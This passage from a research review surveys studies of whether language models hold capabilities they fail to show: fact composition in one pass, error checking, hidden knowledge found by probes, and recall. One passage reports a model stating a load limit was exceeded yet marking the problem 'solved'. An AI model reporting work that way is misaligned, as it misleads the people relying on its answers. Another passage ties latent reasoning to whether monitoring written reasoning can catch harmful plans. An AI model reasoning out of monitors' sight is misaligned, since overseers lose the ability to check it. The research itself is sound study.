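A patch can also succeed without revealing any ability. In the consistency-head experiment, the researchers copied attention patterns from a prompt with mismatched numbers, which made the model act as if the numbers in its own prompt didn't match. The model gave the right verdict more often but still did not check the sum.

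The layer 22 patch is harder to dismiss, because the vector comes from the model's own run on the same problem, at a point before the planted error. In Qwen, the saved vector depends only on the text up to "5 + 8 = 1", which is identical in the correct and incorrect versions, so it can't encode which version is correct. If the researchers patched both versions, as their scoring by pairs suggests, the model received the same vector each time and still usually told the right solution from the wrong one, so it must have used the number written in the solution.

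This doesn't prove that the vector works by delivering the sum. Suppose that Qwen has a second, weaker checking process in its late layers, which the consistency heads normally overrule. Any vector that disrupted those heads might then improve its verdicts. Three controls would help to separate these explanations:

- **A wrong sum.** Take the vector from "7 + 9 = 1", where the model is about to write 16, and add it to the problem with 5 + 8. If the patch delivers a sum, the model should now accept 16 and reject 13.
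- **A random vector.** Add a random vector of the same length. If accuracy rises nearly as much, the benefit comes from disruption.
- **Another layer.** Take the vector from a layer where the probe can't yet read the sum. This patch should fail if the sum is what matters.

Bertolazzi and colleagues report none of these. They tested only whether accuracy fell on prompts with an error just in the equation, and it did not fall markedly. This shows that the patch leaves the model's existing check mostly intact, but not what the added vector contributes.

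Two 2026 papers show why such controls are worth running. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* describes copying activations from a run in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning into a run in which it answered directly. Success fell from 100% to 20.7% as noise replaced the copied vector's direction. Most of the effect depended on what the vector encoded, but about a fifth of the successes didn't.

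Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, tested back-patching on two-step weekday questions, using activations with the wrong answer as a control. In the first run, copying activations from layer 19 to layer 10 gave 33.3% accuracy, and the control gave 31.9%. The patch scored 9 points higher than the control in a second run and about 1 point lower in a third, which used 420 fresh questions. Serval concludes that effects of this size do not reliably show where the second step happens.

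The 81-point gain in Qwen is far too large to dismiss as this sort of instability. It is less clear what information the vector carries. The wrong-sum control would be the most informative test of this because its predicted result is a specific new mistake.

### Which sense of "lacks" applies?

The failure on doubled errors clearly counts as "not shown". All four models did badly on these eight templates when they had to give a verdict immediately.

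There is little reason to call the ability "not reachable". The most obvious test is to ask the model to work out 5 + 8 before it judges the solution. Once it writes "13", the number is part of the text and available even to its lowest layers. Back-patching does something similar inside the model. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report trying this test, but since the models always got the sums right, it would probably catch many of the doubled errors.

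The patch is evidence against "not contained", though how strong depends on what the capability includes. If the vector carries the sum, Qwen already has the correct answer and a way to compare numbers, and the researchers only had to connect them. But checking a sum normally includes making that connection, and the model usually didn't make it in these prompts.

Here too, it would help to compare Qwen with a similar model that can add and match digits but was never trained on examples of anyone checking a calculation. If the same patch made that model catch doubled errors, the result in Qwen would show that Qwen has the necessary parts, not that it had ever learned to check sums. A model that can't add would be a less useful comparison, because the patch would fail there with no sum to copy.

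Training experiments are similarly ambiguous. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, became much better at checking solutions after training on that task, but the training may have taught them the skill.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a model that they had trained to solve number puzzles and check its own answers. Disabling as few as three attention heads could stop the checking. They found similar components in the model before this training. This suggests that the training built on existing components, but it doesn't show that the original model could already use them to check answers.

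### Larger models and reasoning models

Bertolazzi and colleagues offer their explanation only for smaller models. In later work, larger models also missed some errors that they seemed to have the information to catch, though not necessarily for the same reason.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its written solution to a maths problem was wrong. They tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe gave a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one about 95% of the time. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 85%. Yet when models rated their own confidence out of 5, their ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

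A probe like this might only be detecting hard problems. To check, the researchers compared the probe's scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the wrong solutions still scored higher, at 0.48 against 0.28. In the reasoning model, the difference was no longer detectable, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use this signal to improve the models' answers. Replacing activations in Qwen2.5-3B with ones from a correct solution cut accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the original and replacement activations cut it to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors but plays no causal part in the reasoning. This result can't support so strong a claim, because a replacement that makes the output incoherent would fail to improve accuracy whether or not the model uses the signal. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought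 Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports that more precise changes can correct faulty reasoning, in this case changes to individual features in interpretable substitutes for a model's MLPs.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that the activations of reasoning models encode the correctness of an answer more clearly than those of other models, but that reasoning models don't yet use this information efficiently.

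The closest parallel in frontier models comes from engineering. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on problems in which a steel beam or spinning disk was sometimes loaded beyond the point of collapse. Anthropic's Opus 5 accepted 19 of 20 beams with impossible loads, including some loaded 10% to 30% above the limit. In separate questions, it calculated the collapse load with errors hundreds of times smaller than those margins.

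Opus 5 made the missing judgement when asked for it directly. It accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when it had to give a full set of results, but rejected all 40 when Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was possible. It did not wrongly reject any of 40 valid designs in either format. In 10 of the 21 replies that accepted an impossible design, it stated that the limit had been exceeded, then marked the problem "solved". Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main tests without the simpler question.

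## Facts known singly but not combined

A model can retrieve a fact too late to use it, just as it can compute a sum too late. A language model may be able to name the performer of the song "Imagine" and the spouse of John Lennon, yet fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two lookups. The first gives the bridge entity, John Lennon, and the second gives the answer, Yoko Ono.

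Biran, Gottesman and colleagues traced both lookups in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) and concluded that models sometimes find the bridge entity in too late a layer for the second lookup to work. Later studies suggest that timing is only part of the explanation and that many of these failures disappear when the model can write down the bridge entity.

### Two lookups in one pass

The researchers built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They dropped any question that a model could answer with part of the wording missing. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may not need the first lookup.

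They then compared questions that each model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. The second group had between 202 and 595 questions per model.

To read what a model had worked out at each layer, they used Patchscopes. This method copies an activation into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever the activation represents. If the model starts describing John Lennon, the activation probably encoded him. The results suggested three stages:

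1. In the early layers, the model finds the bridge entity at the last word of its description, here "Imagine".
2. In the middle layers, information about the bridge entity moves to the end of the prompt.
3. In the middle and upper layers, the model finds the answer there.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. The researchers suggest that by the time a model identifies Lennon, the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact about his wife. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier on the questions the models got wrong.

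Back-patching repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the patched position. But Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, so in effect they chose the best pair for each question after seeing the results. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of failures would count as repaired.

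The pairs aren't independent, and the successful ones clustered in layers that fit the researchers' explanation, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the repairs. Without a control patch, it's hard to say how many it does explain. The researchers say back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

The three stages may not apply to longer questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B got right, the answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity did at layer 5.6.

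Liu and colleagues propose that models recall several likely entities from the wording of the whole question and pick out the answer in later layers. Patchscopes output is noisy in early layers, but this reversal in Llama remained after their filtering. So a model may still answer correctly even if a researcher can't find the bridge entity in its early layers.

A model can reach the right answer without combining facts. Suppose a prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. A model might answer "United States" just because the actor and the country often appeared in the same training documents. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

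### Teaching models invented facts

A cleaner way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model facts that nobody has written about before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included two-hop questions about 450 such pairs, and the researchers tested the models on 243 others.

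The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them by writing out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the order of the layers caused the failure. If a model stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, it can't look them up in sequence in one pass. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so this alone can't explain chance-level accuracy. Even when the researchers trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, the model couldn't combine them.

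Despite these results, Llama can sometimes combine facts without writing out its reasoning. It gave some correct answers when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It also answered about 20% of questions correctly when one fact was invented and the other came from its original training. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked for the language's release year. No shortcut could have supplied the answer, so Llama must have combined the two facts.

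The researchers suspect that the bridge entity takes the wrong form inside the model. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, but the second lookup needs "Hay" as an input. Writing out the name solves this problem because the model then reads it as ordinary text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that a transformer could know two facts singly but fail to combine them. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts, using 95% of the facts in two-hop training examples and presenting the other 5% only singly. The model learned to combine facts in new ways even when it had seen the first fact only singly, but it never learned to do so when it had seen the second fact only singly.

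The model had found the bridge entity by layer 5 in both cases. But when it learned a fact singly, its lower layers did the lookup and its upper layers only had to turn the result into an output, so the upper layers never learned to do the lookup. This could also explain why putting facts in the right layers didn't help Llama, because a layer can store a fact without being able to retrieve it from the bridge entity's internal representation.

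Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the second half of the pass could reuse lookups learned in the first half. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact had appeared singly, and to 84% when both had. With a Llama-style model and natural-language facts, accuracy in these two cases was 74% and 62%. Like back-patching, weight sharing gives the model a second chance to use its early lookups, but it doesn't require researchers to pick the layers after seeing which ones work. The result is therefore better evidence than back-patching that a model, at least a small one, can contain knowledge that its later layers can't access.

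### Newer models answering immediately

Larger models have become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) tested them in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
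|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The count contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute. A researcher who traced a circuit on the question alone would miss anything the model does at those extra positions.

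All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because nobody can switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but notes a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

Models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt states all of them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more. Each question gave three people's birth years, then said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. When a prompt stated the year directly, every model found it at least 99% of the time. When finding the year required combining two statements, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat the 33% expected from guessing. They scored about 50%, and most of that advantage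 disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a similar task, with tables of all the facts it needed. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly. Single-pass limits found in models of one size and training are therefore a poor guide to what other models can do.

### Comparing and classifying stored facts

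Models also struggle with questions that require applying one simple operation to a stored fact, such as whether someone was born in an even month. In *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this by training small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people.

Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. One of them is Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications. For the tests of classification and comparison, the model read five differently worded versions of each biography, with the sentences shuffled. The researchers set four kinds of task:

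- **Retrieval:** When was Anya born?
- **Classification:** Was Anya born in an even month?
- **Comparison:** Was Anya born in a later month than Sabrina?
- **Inverse search:** Who was born on October 2, 1996?

The model was fine-tuned on questions about some of the people, then tested on others whose biographies it had read but whom it had seen no questions about. It mostly retrieved the facts correctly, with almost 100% accuracy on birth dates and 98% on degree subjects. But a model that could give a full birth date sometimes couldn't give the year alone, because it had learned to produce the year after the month and day.

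The table shows accuracy on classification and comparison after fine-tuning on data about 50,000 people. The last column shows accuracy when the model wrote down the relevant fact, such as "October", before answering. "Luckiness" is an arbitrary score that the researchers gave to each of 100 degree subjects.

| Question | Guessing | Answering immediately | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
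| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Is one birth month later than another? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is one subject luckier than another? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

When the model had to answer without writing out the facts first, it needed far more training than the tasks seem to require. After training on 10,000 people, it was only 75.9% accurate at classifying months as odd or even, although there are just 12 months. A larger model trained on more than 2.5 million examples did barely better than guessing when comparing subjects. Training with written facts didn't help much when the model later had to answer without them.

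The model had learned both the subjects and their scores, as the last column shows, but it couldn't combine them in one pass. A circuit for comparing scores might therefore stay inactive on the immediate version of the question and work normally once the subjects were in the text.

Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar weakness in GPT-4. Without written steps, it correctly compared birth dates for 71.1% of pairs of celebrities born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that it had seen fewer examples from that decade. Dates within one decade are also closer together, which may make them harder to compare.

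### Searching backwards

The model's accuracy on inverse search, which means identifying a person from facts about them, was close to 0%. It failed even when the question gave every other fact about a person and asked only for their first name, and even after training on such questions about half the people. It improved only when the original biographies put some of the facts before the name.

This failure is known as the reversal curse. GPT-4 also showed it when given sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, producing the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

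A reversed question is a fair test only if the original fact supports an answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing a true inverse relation from swapping two names. The invented biographies had roughly three people for every two possible birth dates, so a birth date often didn't identify one person. The near-zero score on questions that gave all the facts is more convincing than a low score on questions that gave only the birth date.

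### Are these weaknesses inherent?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that these weaknesses are inherent to language models. Their controlled training data provides much better evidence for this than a test of GPT-4 could. GPT-4 may correctly answer that Joe Biden was born in an even year only because it read that exact statement, or get the answer wrong only because it had too little practice at such questions.

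Because the biographies are invented, the researchers know which facts the model read, in what order, and that it never saw the test answers. They can also change one feature of the data and retrain. The biographies with facts before names are a positive control for inverse search, because models trained on them could answer the same questions. Badly written questions alone therefore don't explain the near-zero scores.

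But a controlled experiment can only show what happens under the training methods it includes, and "inherent" suggests that no other method would work. The researchers' results don't support this for birth months, which the model classified with 95.3% accuracy after enough practice. Their more careful claim, that models can't manipulate stored knowledge *efficiently*, fits this result better.

Newer models can also do calculations with stored numbers in a single pass. In 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle with this. One of the test questions was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. On a wider set of such sums, they scored 85.7% and 89.0%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, they scored only 7.3% and 36.0%.

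In the 2025 paper, Allen-Zhu writes that models struggle to manipulate stored facts without writing them down, and that teaching them to do so later would take continued pretraining, not just a short round of fine-tuning. This is a claim about how models learn, so a different training method might still succeed.

The reversal curse also depends on training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. The model then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the extra sentences.

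They also proved that this can work in a one-layer transformer. The model gives every possible wife of Bob the same score without the extra sentences, but gives Alice the highest score when they are included. The proof assumes that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite vectors and that attention is fixed, so it shows how reversal could arise but not that large models reverse facts this way.

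*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide words and have the model fill them in. The model could reverse a fact only when training made it predict the first entity, such as Alice in "Alice's husband is Bob". Even then, it seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. If so, finding a circuit that recalls Alice's husband is little evidence about whether the model can recall Bob's wife.

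### Models that write out the steps

Most circuit studies trace a single forward pass, in which the model processes the text so far and predicts one token. A model that reasons in writing runs a new pass for every token. Once it has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the next pass starts at the first layer with Lennon's name in the text, so the early layers can now look up his wife.

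Suppose a researcher traces a direct answer and finds that a model identifies Lennon in layer 20 but stores whom he married in layer 10. This shows that the model can't do those two lookups in that order in one pass. But if it writes "John Lennon", layer 10 can use the name in the next pass. The model has the fact about his marriage, but layer 10 couldn't retrieve it in the first pass because the model hadn't yet identified Lennon.

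The same applies to Anya's birth month. If the model writes "October", it then only has to classify a word in its own text. A trace of the forward pass before it wrote that word can't show how well it would classify it.

Writing helps less with inverse search, because the model still needs something it can look up forwards. In an example from Allen-Zhu and Li, GPT-4 found the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the new number. This works because many copies of the Bible online put the numbers both before and after the verses. Most facts have no such index, although a model could list possible people and check each one's birth date.

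Tracing every forward pass would show how a model reached one answer, but it wouldn't prove that the model lacks the capability. The model might have succeeded if it had written something else first, and there are too many possible texts to trace them all. A claim that a reasoning model can't do a task therefore has to rest on tests with a stated limit on how much reasoning the model can write.

A single-pass circuit is more relevant to the narrower claim that a model can't do a task without writing out the steps. This claim matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that this monitoring would be more reliable if models had to write down the steps of a harmful plan. Their chance-level results with invented facts seem to support the narrower claim, but the same Llama model succeeded when one of the facts was real.

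## Facts a model holds but does not state

When a model fails a two-step question, researchers can check whether it has both facts by asking for each one separately. They can't do this when the question asks for only one fact. The fact may be missing from the model's weights, or it may be there but the prompt doesn't bring it out. Three studies try to tell these cases apart. One reads the model's activations with a probe, another gives the model the text it probably learned the fact from, and the third gives it the first letter of the answer.

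### Ranking answers that a model rarely gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a single question, they measure

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K is 1 if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and averages about 0.5 if the scores are random. K depends on how the answers are scored. External scoring methods use only the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens. The researchers tried three: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it.

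Internal methods can also use activations. The paper's internal method is a linear probe that reads the model's activations after a question and a candidate answer, then estimates whether the answer is right. In the paper's terms, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher K than every external one.

One question in the study asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, so "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are both correct. "BMW" is wrong, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three of the four scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

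| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

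Gemma usually gives the wrong answer, "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. K depends only on this order, so it is perfect even though the probe scores the correct answer "Volvo" only slightly higher than the incorrect "BMW Group".

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and added the right answer if the model hadn't produced it. The probe's K was higher than the best external method's for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so an external K of 0.5 would correspond to an internal K of 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

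For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the right answer appeared in none of the 1,000 samples. After 1,000 failures, the chance of a right answer on any one attempt is very probably below 0.3%. Sampling that prompt is therefore an impractical way to elicit the fact, but the researchers used only one wording of each question and asked for the answer without written reasoning.

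### What a trained probe can show

The probe could have learned the answers during its own training, so Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 questions that were not in the test set. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that nobody named in a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other.

A probe could still learn general tendencies, such as which record labels are most often correct. This wouldn't help with questions about spouses, since nearly every one has a different answer, and the probe beat the external methods on those questions too.

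The probe also can't have learned merely to prefer answers to which the model assigns high probability, because on the test questions it sometimes ranked first a right answer that the model never sampled. That preference would have worked in training, where the right answers were the model's top answers, but it would have ranked the unsampled answers lower.

The comparison with external methods is weaker evidence. The researchers' definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but they tried only three. The probe also learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the model had only an instruction. Asking the model to check an answer was the best external method in every case, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Better prompts might therefore narrow the gap in other models, which would still hold the facts but hide them less.

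Probes that predict only whether a model will answer a question correctly, like those of Yuan and colleagues, are weaker evidence of knowledge because they may just be detecting hard questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that a probe on one model's activations could often predict a second model's success about as well as a probe on the second model's own activations.

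This was partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where two models differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on mathematics. So some of what these probes read is specific to the model, but much of it isn't.

The gain from activations over simpler signals can also be small. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding activations to signals from the model's output improved error detection by 0.002 to 0.06, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gekhman and colleagues largely avoid the problem of difficulty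 by comparing answers to the same question.

A probe can also infer something that the model doesn't store directly. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's own answers did. The activations for a region might contain its average income, for example, or the linear model might infer the income from other things they encode about the region. The approach also worked without labels for the statistic being estimated, but the linear model might still have inferred it from related statistics.

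A probe that finds nothing may be the wrong probe, so its failure does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that probes for truthfulness generalise only within a skill, so one trained on one kind of question may fail on another. Gekhman and colleagues tested a single kind of probe because one success is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists.

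### Separating encoding from recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only models' answers, so they could test models whose activations are not public. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. According to one article, three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

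Each fact goes through two kinds of test:

- **Encoding:** The model reads the article up to the word "bassist" and continues it. In a second version, a question about the bassist replaces the last sentence. The fact counts as encoded if the model gets more than half its answers right in either version.
- **Recall:** The model answers four questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two, in the reverse direction, ask for the band. The model has to get more than half its answers right on all four.

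The researchers sampled eight answers to each question. They tested recall with and without "thinking", where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They never allowed thinking in the encoding tests, because a model might work out a fact it hadn't stored.

These tests covered 13 models. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly and 11% to 12% even with thinking. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts not encoded from 85% to 23%, and failures of recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

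The scoring rule exaggerates the difference between encoding and recall, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one test out of two, but as recalled only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had an independent 92% chance of passing each of the six tests. It would encode 99% of facts and recall only 72%, even though the recall tests were no harder. Real tests of the same fact aren't independent, so the effect should be smaller. When the researchers counted only the questions in the original direction, GPT-5 still failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

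A model might also work out the answer from the article without having stored it. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing facts that are hard to guess from the text. The smallest Gemma model's 85% failure rate suggests that the articles don't reveal the answers, although a larger model could infer more from the same text.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Facts from obscure articles are nearly as likely to be encoded as facts from popular ones, but they are much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. A model's failure to recall an obscure fact is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the fact than it might seem.

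Reversed questions were harder too. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when the models chose from four answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13, and nine did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models associate the two names in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

A model could pick "Love and Money" as Bobby Paterson's band on a multiple-choice test without having any link from Paterson to the band. Because the band's name is one of the options, the model can check it in the direction it learned, by recalling who that band's bassist was. A correct choice does show that the model has the fact in some form, so its failure to name the band without being given options isn't evidence that it lacks the fact.

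### Why thinking helps

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, while GPT-5 gained 19 on reversed questions and 12 on ordinary ones.

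These questions need only one fact, so the need to work through several steps does not obviously explain why thinking helps. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models trained to reason answer correctly more consistently. They therefore rule out the idea that thinking helps these models mainly by making their answers more varied, which would raise the chance that one of them is right.

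They believe that thinking mostly helps a model find a fact it has stored. The much lower recovery rate for facts that were not encoded supports this, but it doesn't rule out that the model infers the answer from other facts. A model that never stored who played bass in Love and Money may also lack the related facts it would need to work out the answer.

The strongest models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only by thinking before they answered. Any test that requires an immediate answer will count these facts as missing.

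### Recovering a word from its first letter

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, studied words instead of facts. They gave six Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 72 billion parameters a definition and asked for the word. Each model had 21 attempts per word: its most likely answer and 20 random samples. All 21 attempts failed for 15% to 29% of the 1,503 English words, depending on the model, and for 57% to 72% of the 903 Chinese words, which were a harder set.

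The researchers then offered four options in four different orders, and counted a word as recognised if the model chose it at least three times and unrecognised if the model chose it at most once. Among the words the models had failed to name, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11 to 1 in English and 5 to 1 in Chinese.

One definition described a belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but it picked the right word, "unilateralism", from the four options in every order. When the researchers added that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never gave the right word in another 20 samples without the hint, or in 20 with a wrong letter.

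After its first answer was rejected, Qwen's response was that it didn't know the word. Across the models, reports of having a word on the tip of the tongue were no more common for words the models could recognise than for words they couldn't. A model's own report therefore can't replace these tests.

The table shows how often a further round of attempts produced the missing word. In Chinese, the hint was the first character.

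| Further attempts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The retry without a hint is needed because a model that fails 21 times to produce a word may still be able to produce it. If the model has a 10% chance of producing the word on each sample, it will miss it in all of 20 samples about 12% of the time. Compared with this matched retry, the correct hint raised production by 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. Step-by-step reasoning without a hint raised it by 31 points in English and 6 in Chinese, compared with a retry with the same number of samples.

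### Recognition or inference from the options?

A model might pass the four-option test by choosing whichever word best fits the definition, even if it couldn't have supplied that word itself. To measure this, Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a decoy, the wrong word that best fitted the definition. The models consistently chose the decoy for 28% to 41% of the definitions. When the right word was an option, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy.

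Inference therefore explains part of their success at recognition, and perhaps more than the decoy rate suggests, because a decoy fits the definition less well than the right word does. Harder wrong options also reduced the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words, to 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese.

The first-letter test avoids this objection because the model has to produce the word with no options to choose from. It also shows that failing to recognise a word is poor evidence that the model lacks it. When given the correct first letter, the models produced 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised.

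The same objection applies to the probe in *Inside-Out*, because the researchers supplied the right answer there too. The probe might favour a name because it suits the question, such as a spouse's name that fits the person's nationality. But the model itself generated most of the competing answers, so they should usually have been plausible as well. Questions about spouses had more than 200 different candidates each on average, so a vague sense of what fits is unlikely to have often put the right one first.

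### Retrieval or a narrower search?

The letter "u" also rules out "isolationism". A hint might therefore work by leaving the model fewer words to choose from, without helping it retrieve the right one.

Xia and colleagues first checked whether the models were making up a plausible string that began with the given letter. They wrote definitions for invented words and gave the first letter or character of each. The models produced the invented word once in almost 3,200 trials. This rules out making up strings, but a search among real words would give the same result, because the prompt asked for a real word.

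A better test gives the first letter of a decoy that fits the definition about as well as the right word. If the hint only narrowed the search, the models should produce the decoy about as often as the right word. In English, they produced the right word 62% of the time and the decoy 33%. This favours retrieval, but the comparison used 44 words, and the true difference could plausibly be from 8 to 48 percentage points. In Chinese, the difference was only about 1 point.

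The researchers conclude that they can't separate the two explanations. Doing so would require reading the word from the model's activations before it received the hint.

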